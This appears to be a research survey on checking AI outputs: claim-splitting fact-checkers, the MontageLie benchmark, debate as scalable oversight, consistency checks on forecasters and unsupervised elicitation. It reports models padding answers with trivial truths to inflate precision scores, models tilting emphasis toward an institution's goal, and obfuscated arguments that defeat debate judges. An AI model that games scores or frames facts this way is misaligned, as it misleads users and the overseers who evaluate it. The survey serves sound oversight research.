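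| Claims from Wikipedia | MiniCheck (stronger) | 80.0% | 74.7% | 71.1% |
| ChatGPT's answers | GPT-4o-mini | 65.3% | 67.3% | 57.9% |

Their explanation is that a short statement is easier to judge, but each additional statement adds another chance that a search will fail or the meaning will be garbled. Suppose a strong checker judges 80% of whole passages and 95% of single statements correctly. If a passage has five statements and the errors are independent, the checker will get all five right only 77% of the time, so splitting makes it slightly less accurate. Splitting would help a weak checker that judges 60% of passages and 92% of statements correctly, raising its accuracy on passages to 66%.

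In most other results, splitting also helps only under certain conditions. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) found that splitting clearly helped when each piece had its own matching evidence, but made no difference or did harm when the pieces shared evidence gathered for the whole claim. *MiniCheck* (2024) reports that splitting barely changed GPT-4's accuracy but multiplied the cost by two to four.

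Splitting is still useful. *CREDENCE* (2026) points out that when the evidence strongly supports two parts of a claim, a checker that judges the claim whole may overlook a third part that the evidence contradicts. Bad splits may also be getting rarer. *VetScore* (2026), which presents a checker for veterinary answers, reports problems in 11 of 120 inspected splits, and correcting them hardly changed the scores. But *Formal Methods for Fact-Checking and Information Integrity* (2026), a survey, found no criterion that guarantees that splitting a claim preserves its truth. Two precision scores are therefore comparable only if the same method split both texts.

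### Padding with easy truths

A model can improve its precision by adding statements that nobody would dispute, just as an adviser can improve a Brier score by adding forecasts that are almost sure to come true. A biography with six true statements out of ten scores 60%. If the model adds ten more like "She is a person", the score rises to 16/20, or 80%, though all four errors remain.

In *CORE*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) deliberately trained models to state the obvious or repeat themselves. Ordinary biographies from the model Mistral had a FActScore of 54.0%. A version trained to state the obvious scored 83.0%, and one trained to repeat itself scored 78.0%. Even GPT-2, a far weaker model, scored 82.2% by stating the obvious.

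Their remedy is a filter that runs between splitting and checking. It starts from a list of platitudes that hold for almost any subject, such as "this person exists". It gives each statement in the text a weight of −log p, where p is the probability that the statement is true given only those platitudes. With natural logarithms, a statement that is 99% likely to be true of anyone has a weight of 0.01, while one true of one person in a thousand has a weight of 6.9. The filter discards statements that follow from the platitudes. From the rest, it picks the set with the greatest total weight in which no statement implies another, and only this set counts towards precision.

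With the filter, the ordinary biographies scored 49.6%, the obvious ones 36.2% and the repetitive ones 21.9%. The filter removes the reward for padding, but it doesn't measure whether an informative statement is important. For example, a person's shoe size is far more surprising than their profession, but usually less important.

### True statements that make a false account

Suppose the arsenic sensor failed a trial in Nepal, the team replaced its electrode, and the sensor then passed a trial in Ghana. A rival's report reverses the order of the trials: "The sensor passed a trial in Ghana. The team then replaced its electrode. After that, it failed a trial in Nepal." A reader would conclude that the new electrode had broken the sensor. But a program that splits the report into three events gives the report a precision of 100%, because all three events took place.

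Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025), in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, tested checkers on 1,303 cases of this kind, which they called MontageLie. They built each case as follows:

1. They took a summary of a television episode or a literary text, together with the full source.
2. A language model broke the summary into a list of events in chronological order.
3. A program shuffled the list to four degrees. In the version that should be easiest to detect, 80% to 90% of all pairs of events were in the wrong order, and in the hardest only 5% to 15% were.
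4. The model wrote a new account from each shuffled list, adding one event at a time as if it had happened after everything already in the text.
5. The model also retold the true and false accounts in other styles, for example with flashbacks, to test whether a change of style alone would fool a checker.

In one example, Mike is violent towards Amy, who leaves him and later goes out with John. The false account puts the outing first, so that it seems to have provoked the violence. Each event in such an account is true, but the account still contains a falsehood, because telling events one after another implies that they happened in that order. People inspected 200 of the false accounts and found that nearly all had changed the meaning of the original while keeping its events intact.

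The table gives the probability that a checker scores a true account above a false one. Guessing would give 50%.

| Checker | Easiest cases | Hardest cases | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore, fact by fact | 50.9% | 49.7% | 50.5% |
| AlignScore, sentence by sentence | 56.5% | 56.3% | 56.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini, reading the whole text | 68.8% | 58.6% | 64.2% |
| DoveScore, checking facts and order | 69.1% | 57.9% | 65.3% |

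FActScore did no better than guessing. It used GPT-4o-mini as its judge, and the same model scored nearly 14 percentage points higher when it read the whole account instead of judging the facts separately. Zheng and colleagues tested only models from 2024 and 2025, and today's models would probably do much better when reading the whole text. A stronger model would help a fact-by-fact checker much less, because splitting the text discards the order of the facts before the model judges them.

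DoveScore is their own remedy. It sorts statements into events and descriptions, and calculates

score = α × E × O + (1 − α) × D

where α is the share of statements that are events, E is the share of events that the source supports, and D is the share of descriptions it supports. O is 1 minus the share of event pairs in the wrong order. The sensor example shows what this formula repairs and what it misses.

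| Account | Likely impression | Precision | DoveScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed in Nepal, new electrode, passed in Ghana | The team fixed a fault | 100% | 100% |
| Passed in Ghana, new electrode, failed in Nepal | The new electrode broke the sensor | 100% | 0% |
| New electrode, passed in Ghana | The sensor has never failed | 100% | 100% |
| The true order, then "so we should buy 10,000" | The trials justify a large order | 100% | 100% |

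The third account omits the failure, and neither score can detect the omission. *The Deliberative Illusion* (2026) similarly notes that when a discussion among AI agents loses caveats or counterevidence, the remaining facts can mislead. A checker that drops recommendations as unverifiable does not check whether the fourth account's conclusion follows from the trials.

Even the first account may mislead readers about cause, since the sensor could have passed in Ghana because the water there was easier to test. *Logical Soundness is not a Reliable Criterion for Neurosymbolic Fact-Checking with LLMs* (2026) gives a similar example. Someone who reads that John and Marilyn fought and then broke up will assume that the fight led to the break-up, although John may have decided to leave before the fight.

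Emphasis can also mislead, and language models readily change it. In *JANUS*, Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou (2026) gave 12 model configurations 160 scenarios, each with three facts in favour of a decision and three against. The models summarised the facts once as a neutral adviser and once for an institution with a goal, such as increasing enrolment. The goal hardly affected which facts they included. But with a goal, they put favourable facts ahead of unfavourable ones more often (by 4 to 17 percentage points), and all 12 shifted their wording in the institution's favour, such as by calling a maximum cost "just $8,900". The study didn't measure whether this changed readers' decisions.

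### Scoring links and coverage

One response to these problems is to check how statements depend on each other. *Mr.LHDR* (2026), a benchmark for research agents, includes a diagram for each question that shows which intermediate conclusions the answer depends on. An agent's credit for a conclusion depends on whether it also got the prerequisites right, so a lucky final answer earns less. This works because the benchmark's designers already know the answer and how to reach it. Somebody would first have to draw such a diagram for the foundation's choice between the sensor and the well tests, which is the same problem Carlsmith faced in choosing his premises.

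Scoring coverage is a response to omission. *FactCorrector* (2026) sets out a measure from the researchers who built SAFE, which combines precision with recall, the share of what a text should contain that it does contain. If a good answer should have K supported facts and a text has S, its recall is S/K, up to a maximum of 1. The combined score is

F1@K = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

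This formula counts facts regardless of their content, so it increases the reward for padding. If K is 20, the biography with six true statements out of ten has a precision of 0.6, a recall of 0.3 and a combined score of 0.4. Adding fourteen true platitudes would raise its precision to 0.83, its recall to 1 and its combined score to 0.91.

Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026), in *Beyond Precision*, avoid this by using outside sources to collect the facts that an answer should include. An AI judge rates each fact from 1 to 5 on its relevance to the question and on how central it is to the topic, and these ratings determine the fact's weight. Suppose the sensor's failure in Nepal has a weight of 1 and the other two events 0.5 each. An account that omits the failure covers two of the three events but has a weighted recall of only 1/2. In their tests, six fairly small models covered 3% to 11% of the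 reference facts for biographies, and did better on the most important facts than on the full set.

Choosing the weights requires some of the judgment that splitting was supposed to replace. To give the failure in Nepal a high weight, the judge must already understand why it matters to someone deciding whether to buy sensors. The method also can't penalise a text for omitting something that none of the sources mention.

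### Debate

In a debate, two AI models argue for opposing answers in front of a weaker judge, who may be a person or another model. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed this in 2018 as a way to supervise systems that know more than their supervisors. Suppose one model argues that the sensor is ready for use, and the other replies that the team filtered the water before the trial in Ghana. The judge can check this by reading one paragraph of the trial report, without assessing the whole case. Debate could catch facts presented in a misleading order or an important omission, if the opponent notices the problem and the judge understands why it matters.

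Researchers often compare debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer and the judge questions it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reports that in several experiments, judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy when the consultant argued for the wrong answer half the time. Consultancy is a weak baseline, however, because the judge may hear only the case for the wrong answer. According to *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), early experiments on reading comprehension often found no improvement over simple baselines.

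*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) accounts for what judges believed before the debate, so answers they already knew don't count as gains from debate. Human judges became more accurate, but the results for AI judges were mixed. In one setting, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4% (p = 0.044) and lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85.3% to 78.9% (p = 0.068). Neither result is strong evidence alone, but a developer can't assume that debate will help whichever model it uses as a judge.

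The gap in ability between the debaters and the judge also matters. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes a 2025 study of four oversight games, in which debate had the highest success rate for a given gap, but every method did worse as the supervised system grew stronger. Making the debaters cooperate may help weak judges. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, the models reduce their disagreement to a few simpler points that the judge can check, much as the forecasters in the adversarial collaboration looked for cruxes. The method raised judges' accuracy by 12.9% on average.

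All these forms of debate work only if someone can point to the mistake. Suppose a cost-effectiveness estimate is the product of 35 quantities, and its author has rounded each one up by 2%. The final figure is about twice what it should be (1.02³⁵ ≈ 2.0), but an opponent who challenges any one quantity will seem to be quibbling.

A long argument is even harder to judge when the opponent knows that its conclusion is wrong but can't find the error. Debate researchers call this an obfuscated argument. For example, an argument might have 100 steps, one of them false, and each step might look 99% certain to both the opponent and the judge. An opponent who challenges a step at random has a 99% chance of picking a sound one, and the judge will then probably side with the model that made the argument.

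The opponent could object that 100 independent steps, each 99% certain, give the conclusion only a 37% chance of being right. But a judge who always accepted this objection would also reject correct arguments of the same length. In mathematics, a computer can avoid the problem by verifying every step of a proof exactly, but nobody can do that for a step such as "governments will react to an AI disaster as they did to Chernobyl".

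## Testing whether answers agree with each other when the truth is unknown

Fact-checkers and debate judges have to recognise mistakes, but no one can do that for a single judgment by a chess program that plays better than any human. But if the program rates a position as a likely win for White, and then as a likely loss for White after someone rotates the board, even a beginner can see that at least one rating is wrong.

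Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) turned this idea into a general method in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*. A tester finds questions whose correct answers must be related in a known way, whatever those answers are, and looks for cases where the model's answers break the relation.

### Chess positions, forecasts and court cases

The chess engine Leela Chess Zero rates each position from −1 (a loss) to 1 (a win). Fluri and colleagues collected pairs of positions that should have the same rating. For example, if a player has only one legal move, making it cannot change who should win. Rotating or mirroring the board doesn't change this either, if there are no pawns and neither player can castle.

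Leela usually passed. Its ratings differed by more than 0.25 in only 0.05% of 400,000 forced moves and 0.6% of 200,000 rotated or mirrored boards. But some failures were severe. In a position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move. After that move it gave Black no chance, because the move let White threaten checkmate. Random testing also missed many of the worst failures. An algorithm that kept altering positions to increase the disagreement found up to nine times as many.

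To test forecasts, the researchers put together 380 questions, most of them from an existing dataset, with 1,220 variants in all. The table shows how often each of two OpenAI models gave answers that conflicted strongly, meaning by more than 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. For the last column, the researchers told GPT-4 to work out the opposite of each question and answer both together.

| Check | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 | GPT-4, answering the opposite too |
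|---|---|---|---|
| An event and its negation | 52.6% | 10.9% | 2.9% |
| Rewordings of one question | 30.8% | 12.5% | 17.3% |
| Quantities that can only rise, or only fall, over time | 42.0% | 16.0% | not tested |
| Bayes' rule, which links the chance of A given B to that of B given A | 68.6% | 58.8% | 68.6% |

The instructions nearly eliminated strong conflicts between an event and its negation but didn't help with the other two checks, where the increases of about five cases each may be due to chance. A model can therefore learn to pass one check without becoming more consistent in general.

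In the legal tests, GPT-3.5-turbo decided whether 1,560 real suspects should get bail, then decided again after researchers made the suspects' criminal records better or worse. For 78 suspects, it refused bail on the real record but granted it on a worse one. We can tell that something went wrong in these cases without knowing who deserves bail.

### Betting against a forecaster

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, automated the forecasting tests and extended them to ten checks. Their program works as follows:

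1. It collects questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold, and has a language model write others from news articles.
2. A language model combines them into related questions. From one question about an American law and another about a Canadian policy, it might write a third asking whether both will happen.
3. Further calls to a model discard pairs that have nothing to do with each other, and reject new questions whose wording doesn't fit the intended logic.
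4. The forecaster answers every question separately, without seeing the others.
5. The program measures how badly the answers conflict.

The arsenic adviser's forecasts illustrate three of the checks. The adviser gave the sensor a 70% chance of passing its trial and another funder an 80% chance of paying for project B. By the negation rule, the chance that the sensor doesn't pass must be 30%. By the conjunction rule, the chance that both events happen must be at least 50%, because 70% and 80% add up to 50 points more than 100%, and at most 70%, because both events can't be more likely than the sensor passing alone. The conditional rule gives an exact figure instead of a range. If the adviser thinks the other funder would have a 90% chance of paying if the sensor passed, the chance of both must be 0.7 × 0.9, or 63%.

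To compare violations of different rules, Paleka and colleagues calculate how much money a trader could make by betting against the forecaster. Suppose a forecaster gives each of two rival candidates a 60% chance of winning an election, and will buy or sell bets at those prices. A trader sells the forecaster a contract on each candidate that pays $1 if that candidate wins. The trader receives $1.20 and will pay out at most $1.00, because only one candidate can win. Traders call a guaranteed profit like this arbitrage.

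At fixed prices the trader could repeat this forever, so a tiny inconsistency would be worth as much as a huge one. Paleka and colleagues therefore imagine a market whose prices move as people trade. Someone who moves the price of an event from p to q earns log(q/p) if the event happens and log((1 − q)/(1 − p)) if it doesn't. The trader's best choice is to move both candidates from 60% to 50%. If either candidate wins, the profit is

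log(0.5/0.6) + log(0.5/0.4) = −0.182 + 0.223 ≈ 0.041

If both lose, the profit is larger. The arbitrage measure is the largest profit the trader can guarantee, which here is 0.041. Paleka and colleagues count a check as failed if the measure reaches 0.01, roughly the score of a forecaster who gives an event a 50% chance and its negation 60%.

The measure is more sensitive near 0% and 100%. A forecaster who gives an event 89% and its negation 1% is also off by ten points, but scores about 0.057. This makes sense because the difference between a 1% and an 11% chance matters more for most decisions than the difference between 50% and 60%.

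OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the best reasoning models at the time of the tests, failed 58% of the negation checks on questions from the forecasting sites, 24% of the conjunction checks and 41% of the conditional checks.

### How well consistency tracked accuracy

Paleka and colleagues used questions that had already resolved, so they could compare consistency with Brier scores. In the table, a positive correlation means that forecasters with larger violations were less accurate. The last column shows whether a forecaster who answered 50% to every question would pass.

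| Check | Rule | Correlation, forecasting sites | Correlation, news questions | 50% to everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 | passes |
| Paraphrase | Equivalent questions get equal answers | 0.57 | 0.13 | passes |
| Consequence | If A implies B, P(A) ≤ P(B) | 0.51 | 0.21 | passes |
| Conjunction | P(A and B) lies within the limits set by P(A) and P(B) | 0.68 | 0.54 | passes |
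| Disjunction | P(A or B) lies within the limits set by P(A) and P(B) | 0.14 | −0.24 | passes |
| Both together | P(A) + P(B) = P(A and B) + P(A or B) | 0.20 | 0.02 | passes |
| Exclusive parts | P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B but not A) | 0.20 | 0.63 | fails |
| Conditional | P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 | fails |
| Two conditionals | The same rule for three events | 0.78 | 0.75 | fails |
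| Expected evidence | P(A) is the average of P(A given B) and P(A given not B), weighted by the chance of B | 0.20 | −0.11 | passes |
| All ten | | 0.62 | 0.49 | |

The two conditional checks were the most reliable guides to accuracy. An uninformed forecaster who answers 50% to everything fails both, as well as the check on exclusive parts. On the news questions, these three checks had the highest correlations with accuracy. That may be a coincidence, but it would make sense for a check to be a better measure of knowledge if forecasters can't pass it by always answering 50%.

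These correlations come from at most 14 forecasters, several of which were the same model with different instructions. With so few, a correlation below about 0.5 could easily be chance. Better models also tend to be more consistent and more accurate, so consistency might only reflect general ability. Paleka and colleagues tested this by comparing Brier scores with error rates on MMLU, a broad exam that contains no forecasting. The correlations were 0.55 and 0.38, only slightly lower than for the ten checks combined. A second measure of inconsistency, which allows for random noise in the answers, correlated more strongly with Brier scores, at 0.85 and 0.66.

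In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) found a stronger relationship among 15 more recent models. (A Dutch book is a set of bets that makes a profit whatever happens.) They gave each model 60 days of a stock's returns and asked, in 14 separate sessions, for the chance that the next day's return would fall within various ranges. In one case, a model gave 40.00% to a small fall, 38.33% to a small rise, and 81.67% to a small change in either direction, although the first two add up to only 78.33%.

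Ranking the models by consistency gave nearly the same order as ranking them by Brier score, with a rank correlation of 0.91. But the Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216, while inconsistency varied about a hundredfold. Some models may also have seen the outcomes in training, which would have made their answers more accurate and more consistent.

Even a perfect correlation across models would only help someone choose which model to ask, and wouldn't show whether a particular answer was right.

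### Passing without knowing anything

Answering 50% to every question passes seven of the ten checks in the table. A forecaster who knows nothing about the events can pass all ten by treating each event as an independent toss of a fair coin. This forecaster gives 50% to any single event, 25% to two events both happening, 75% to at least one of the two happening, and 50% to one event given that another has happened. These answers earn a Brier score of 0.25 on the original questions.

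Forecasts can also be consistent but confidently wrong. Andrews and Sarkar give the example of a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150%. The forecaster will lose a great deal of money, but the forecasts are consistent because no bet against them is guaranteed to win.

The adviser gave 65% to project A leading to more tested wells and 55% to the opposite. These add up to 120%, so at least one must be wrong by ten points or more. Andrews and Sarkar's measure extends this reasoning to any number of answers. It is the profit a trader can guarantee for every dollar of bets, and they prove that it equals the smallest error that could account for the conflict. If the measure is 0.10, every set of consistent probabilities differs from at least one answer by at least ten points. The true probabilities are consistent, so at least one answer must be at least ten points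 from the truth.

For Mistral Small 3.2, the least consistent model in the tests, the measure averaged 0.199. This means that on an average day, at least one of its 14 probabilities was off by about 20 percentage points or more. For GPT-OSS-120B, the most consistent model, the corresponding error was at least 0.2 points. Its real errors could have been much larger, because the measure gives only a minimum.

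A model can also pass a consistency test because it sees the related questions together. When Andrews and Sarkar asked GPT-OSS-120B all 14 questions at once, its inconsistency almost disappeared. The model may have reasoned better about the stock, or it may only have adjusted its numbers to add up. To rule out the second explanation, a tester has to ask the questions separately.

### Making the answers agree

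Inconsistent answers must contain an error, and correcting the inconsistency makes them more accurate overall, but often by very little. Suppose a forecaster gives each of the two candidates a 60% chance, and one of them wins. The forecaster's Brier scores are 0.16 for the winner and 0.36 for the loser, an average of 0.26. Moving both forecasts to 50% improves the average to 0.25, whichever candidate wins. But the score for the winner worsens from 0.16 to 0.25, so someone who only wanted to know about that candidate gets a less accurate forecast.

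When two answers contradict each other, logic alone doesn't show which one to change. Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, imagine a forecaster who gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least one percentage point and a 50% chance of winning by at least five. The second event cannot be likelier than the first, so a program might set both to 45%. If the true chances are 50% and 40%, both forecasts improve. If they are 40% and 30%, the second forecast improves but the first, which was exactly right, gets worse.

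Paleka and colleagues tried correcting GPT-4o-mini's forecasts automatically, using a program that generated related questions, found the trader's best prices and used those as the new forecasts. The forecasts became more consistent on the rules the program was correcting, but not reliably more consistent on other rules or more accurate. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) reports that training a small model to forecast with reinforcement learning cut its arbitrage violations by 15% overall and by 75% on conjunctions, but made its negation violations worse.

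Yuan and colleagues had more success by using the reasoning behind the forecasts. They asked a version of GPT-5.1 with web search to forecast related questions, then gave all its probabilities and reasoning to a second, smaller model they had trained to reconcile them. The table compares this method with simpler ones on 1,587 real questions. "Nested events" are pairs like the two margins of victory.

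| Method | Change in Brier score | Change in conflicts between nested events |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model that reads the reasoning | −9.3% | −83% |
| Average of ten separate forecasts | −6.6% | −53% |
| Moving to the nearest consistent numbers | −2.8% | −100% |
| Untrained model that reconciles the answers | +4.0% | −100% |

The untrained model made the forecasts perfectly consistent but less accurate. The trained one left some conflicts in place but improved accuracy the most. Without the reasoning, its improvement shrank to 2.7%, so most of the benefit seems to come from evidence that the forecaster had found for one question and overlooked for another. In training, Yuan and colleagues gave roughly equal weight to accuracy, consistency and staying close to the original forecasts. Measuring accuracy required real outcomes, so this method can't train a model on questions that never resolve.

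### Questions that will never resolve

Conceptual questions, such as whether an argument about AI risk is sound, often have no outcome to check answers against, so consistency is one of the few things anyone can test. ACCoRD (Assessment of Consistency in Conceptual Reasoning Domains), a benchmark from Redwood Research and Anthropic, tests consistency on a large scale. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) describes ACCoRD as one part of the index.

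Language models wrote nearly 14,000 constraints of 18 types for ACCoRD, and an automatic checker screened them. Each constraint links several questions that ask for either probabilities or an order of preference. For example, if one copy of a model gives the probability of A and another gives the probability of both A and B, the second probability must not be higher than the first. Similarly, a model that prefers one policy to a second and the second to a third should not prefer the third to the first.

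Only the 567 constraints that Cooper and colleagues themselves checked and approved count towards the score. This caution seems sensible, because a model may interpret a fuzzy term, such as Carlsmith's "strategic awareness", in two ways without mentioning it. A program would then report a contradiction where there was only an ambiguity.

On ACCoRD's scale, 0 means random guessing and 100 means perfect consistency. The highest-scoring models in August 2026 were still well below 100, and Cooper and colleagues were very uncertain about when models would reach it. By contrast, *LogiConBench* reports that leading models already exceed 95% on older tests of logical consistency. Models that can apply the rules of logic to simple statements may still fail to apply them to their own opinions on difficult questions.

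Cooper and colleagues treat inconsistent answers to a set of questions as a good reason not to trust a model's reasoning about those questions by default, but they don't infer that consistent answers make the reasoning trustworthy. A model that rigidly applied a crude theory of ethics could answer every moral question in the benchmark with perfect consistency, while a thoughtful philosopher who saw merit in several theories might well be less consistent.

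### Rewording, reordering and irrelevant remarks

Rotating a chess board and rewording a question are both robustness checks. In Paleka and colleagues' tests, o1-mini gave noticeably different probabilities to two wordings of the same question 56% of the time for questions from forecasting sites and 53% of the time for news questions.

The legal tests show that trying only random rewordings can make a model look much more robust than it is. Fluri and colleagues used a model that reads the facts of a case and predicts whether a country has violated the European Convention on Human Rights. When they reworded a fact at random, the prediction rarely changed. When they reworded the fact to which the model gave the most weight, half of its "no violation" predictions flipped.

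Irrelevant remarks can also make a model's answers less consistent. Andrews and Sarkar added a note to every question about a stock, such as "I had coffee this morning, by the way" or a comment that the user's phone battery was at 70%. Most of their seven notes significantly increased GPT-OSS-120B's inconsistency, by about tenfold in the worst cases. The notes with the largest effects said that the user felt optimistic or had a gut feeling of "around 70%". Because the model's inconsistency was tiny without the notes, even a tenfold increase proves errors of only about two percentage points.

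The context of a question may have more serious effects when an AI model judges other models' work. *Aligning Judge Models to be Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (Liao, Nadeem and colleagues, 2026) describes a chatbot response that encouraged a user to give melatonin to a 10-year-old. Claude Haiku 5.5 found that the response broke a rule against regulated advice when it was given only that rule, but found no violation when it was given OpenAI's whole rulebook, which contains the rule. Every model tested became less consistent as the number of rules grew, and the errors were almost always too lenient. Asking the judge to reason in a structured way didn't reliably help, but further training and clearer rules did. Comparing a judge's verdicts can show that it has applied a rule in two ways, but somebody still has to decide which reading of the rule is right.

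Changing the order of the options tests whether a judge favours one position. Suppose a judge compares 100 pairs of research proposals and picks the first in 70 of them. If the judge again picks the first in 70 after the order of each pair is swapped, it must have chosen a different proposal in at least 40 pairs. Counting the answers from both orders, as Csaszar and colleagues did in the Kickstarter tournament, largely cancels out a general preference for the first option. The judge may still have poor reasons for the preferences that remain. The NVIDIA *SCORE Leaderboard*, which tests models with reworded questions and similar changes, describes the expected answers as equivalent but "not necessarily correct".

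### Training for coherence alone

Some researchers have also used coherence to get correct answers from a model when nobody can supply them, which they call unsupervised elicitation. They hope that a capable model already represents which statements are true, and that true statements fit together in a way that false ones don't.

One such method, contrast-consistent search, pairs each claim with the answer "yes" and then "no", and records the model's internal activity each time. It then looks for a pattern in that activity that gives the two versions confident and opposite scores. Another method looks for a set of true and false labels that are logically consistent and that the model can predict from one another. On standard benchmarks with small training sets, this second method has matched the results of training on correct labels.

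Properties other than truth also satisfy these conditions. Claims can be consistently left-wing or right-wing, polite or rude, or the sort of thing a particular person would agree with. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested whether the methods would find one of these properties instead of truth. They used Llama 3.1 models and data with known answers, but hid the answers from the methods during training.

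In one test, the model had to pick the correct one of two solutions to a school mathematics problem. When the researchers mentioned a character who agreed with a randomly chosen solution, the accuracy of most methods fell by more than ten percentage points. Extra punctuation had less effect, and a change of tense had almost none.

The failure was worse on political statements. When the instructions asked whether each statement was factually correct, all but one kind of method produced labels that matched the speaker's political side better than the facts, so the labels could be coherent without showing whether the statements were true.

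Two further tests used conditions that are likely in real use. A developer who wants to detect malicious computer commands may have thousands of safe examples and few or no harmful ones. When at least 99% of the training examples were safe, the methods that learned from them had at most a 75% chance of ranking a random safe command sequence above a random malicious one. A method that learned instead from labelled comparisons of numbers, an easy task with known answers, reached 87% with the larger Llama model but only 67% with the smaller one.

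In the other test, Canavan and colleagues mixed mathematics with claims about what governments ought to do. The methods were about equally confident about both, when they should have been confident about the mathematics and unsure about the politics. This is a problem for using coherence on fuzzy tasks, where a confident answer may hide that experts have no agreed standard.

Combining several methods, or adding some easy labelled examples, helped in some cases but solved none of the three problems reliably. Canavan and colleagues didn't test methods that retrain the whole model, and some of their data mixtures were artificial, so improved versions may do better. They could measure these failures only because they had the correct answers. A developer who applied the same methods to questions people can't answer would get a coherent set of labels whether those labels matched the truth or the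 speakers' politics.

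## Predicting which research idea will succeed

Researchers can usually check an idea in machine learning by trying it and measuring the result, which they can't do with most conceptual questions. Trying an idea can take weeks of work and a lot of computing time, so they have to judge which ideas are promising before testing them. Published papers record the results of thousands of earlier attempts, and these can serve as an answer key if the question is narrowed from "Is this a promising idea?" to "Which of these two ideas will score higher?"

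### Picking the winner from two descriptions

Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, built a test of this kind. One pair might consist of two methods for jailbreaking a language model, which means getting it to ignore its safety training. The predictor reads a description of each method and a list of benchmarks, and has to say which method will win on more of them. The researchers built the pairs as follows:

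1. A language model read papers from AI conferences and discarded those that didn't test a method, such as papers "rethinking" a topic.
2. It took the methods and their scores from the results tables and described each method without mentioning its results.
3. The researchers paired only methods from the same paper, because two papers may test their methods under different conditions.
4. The method that led on most benchmarks counted as the winner. The researchers dropped ties and pairs with fewer than three benchmarks.
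5. Students checked the test pairs against the papers. In the first of four rounds of cross-checking they found that 11% of the sampled answers were wrong, and in the last round 2.5%.

This produced 6,000 pairs for training and 1,585 for testing. Every test pair includes at least one idea that appeared after the training data of the base model, GPT-4.1, ended on 1 June 2024. The finished system combines an agent that looks up relevant earlier papers with a version of GPT-4.1 trained on the 6,000 outcomes. It chose the winner in 77% of the test pairs. GPT-4.1 scored 51.9% when given the same papers but not trained on the outcomes.

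The system had to choose the same winner when the researchers reversed the order of the two ideas, as in several of the tests below. Under this rule, a random guesser would be right 25% of the time by guessing anew for each order, or 50% by keeping the same guess for both. A score of 52% could therefore reflect some knowledge or just consistent guessing.

To compare the system with people, the researchers recruited 25 experts on language models and gave them 45 of the harder pairs. Five experts judged each pair, spending about nine minutes apiece. The majority was right on 22 pairs (48.9%), and the system was right on 29 (64.4%). With so few pairs, the size of the lead is uncertain. But the experts showed little sign of skill. They agreed with their own majority 75% of the time, and five people guessing at random would do so 69% of the time.

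A predictor could do well without understanding the ideas, for example by always choosing the newer or more complicated one. Wen and colleagues split the test pairs by whether the newer idea had won and found similar accuracy in each group. They also added the names of famous laboratories to the losing idea's description, which hardly affected the system. They then had a language model propose other features that might sway the system, and tested 289 of them. On average, the system was right on 81.3% of pairs in which the winner had more of the feature, and on 68.5% of the rest. It did worst when the simpler or less specialised idea had won. Some of that gap may be unavoidable, since a complicated idea that fails is hard to spot, but surface features probably account for part of the system's 77% accuracy.

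### Training on leaderboards

In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) took 11,488 pairs from public leaderboards, which rank methods by their score on one benchmark, and kept 869 for testing. They trained two versions of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, one to name the winner directly and the other to write out its reasoning first. The table shows how often each model was right in both orders.

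| Model | Language leaderboards | Other fields, 2024 onwards | Pairs from Wen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B before training | 25.3% | 12.6% | 20.1% |
| Trained to name the winner | 77.1% | 45.7% | 63.4% |
| Trained to reason first | 71.4% | 49.1% | 67.5% |
| GPT-5 | 61.1% | 46.0% | not tested |

Training on outcomes turned a model that predicted no better than chance into one that predicted better than GPT-5 which ideas would succeed on language leaderboards. But the training and test ideas came from the same years, so the model was not forecasting future research. On newer work in other fields, such as speech synthesis and predicting the properties of molecules, small models trained this way only matched GPT-5.

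Leaderboards also mix results from different papers, which Wen and colleagues had avoided comparing. A method may rank higher because its inventors used a larger model, and newer methods tend to rank higher because the field has progressed. When the gap in scores was large, nearly all the trained models were biased towards newer ideas. The version that reasoned before answering often gave superficial reasons, such as that one idea was "more recent", although the descriptions contained no dates. It was still right 71% of the time, so its accuracy is weak evidence of the quality of its explanations.

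Other researchers narrow the question further by comparing finished programs. *Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?* (2026) asks a model which of several programs will perform best, and its instructions forbid choosing one merely because it is more complex. In *AI Research Preference Models* (2026), the judge may run small pilot experiments before choosing. *MLE-World* (2026) trains a small model on 497,056 programs to predict what a program will output, and tests whether the model's confidence shows which predictions to distrust. Mistakes do fairly little harm here, because a developer who doubts a prediction can run the program.

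### Only the ideas that someone published

The pairs from papers and leaderboards include only ideas that somebody thought were worth testing and whose results seemed worth publishing. A laboratory deciding what to do next chooses from a longer list of ideas, many of which will fail and never be written up.

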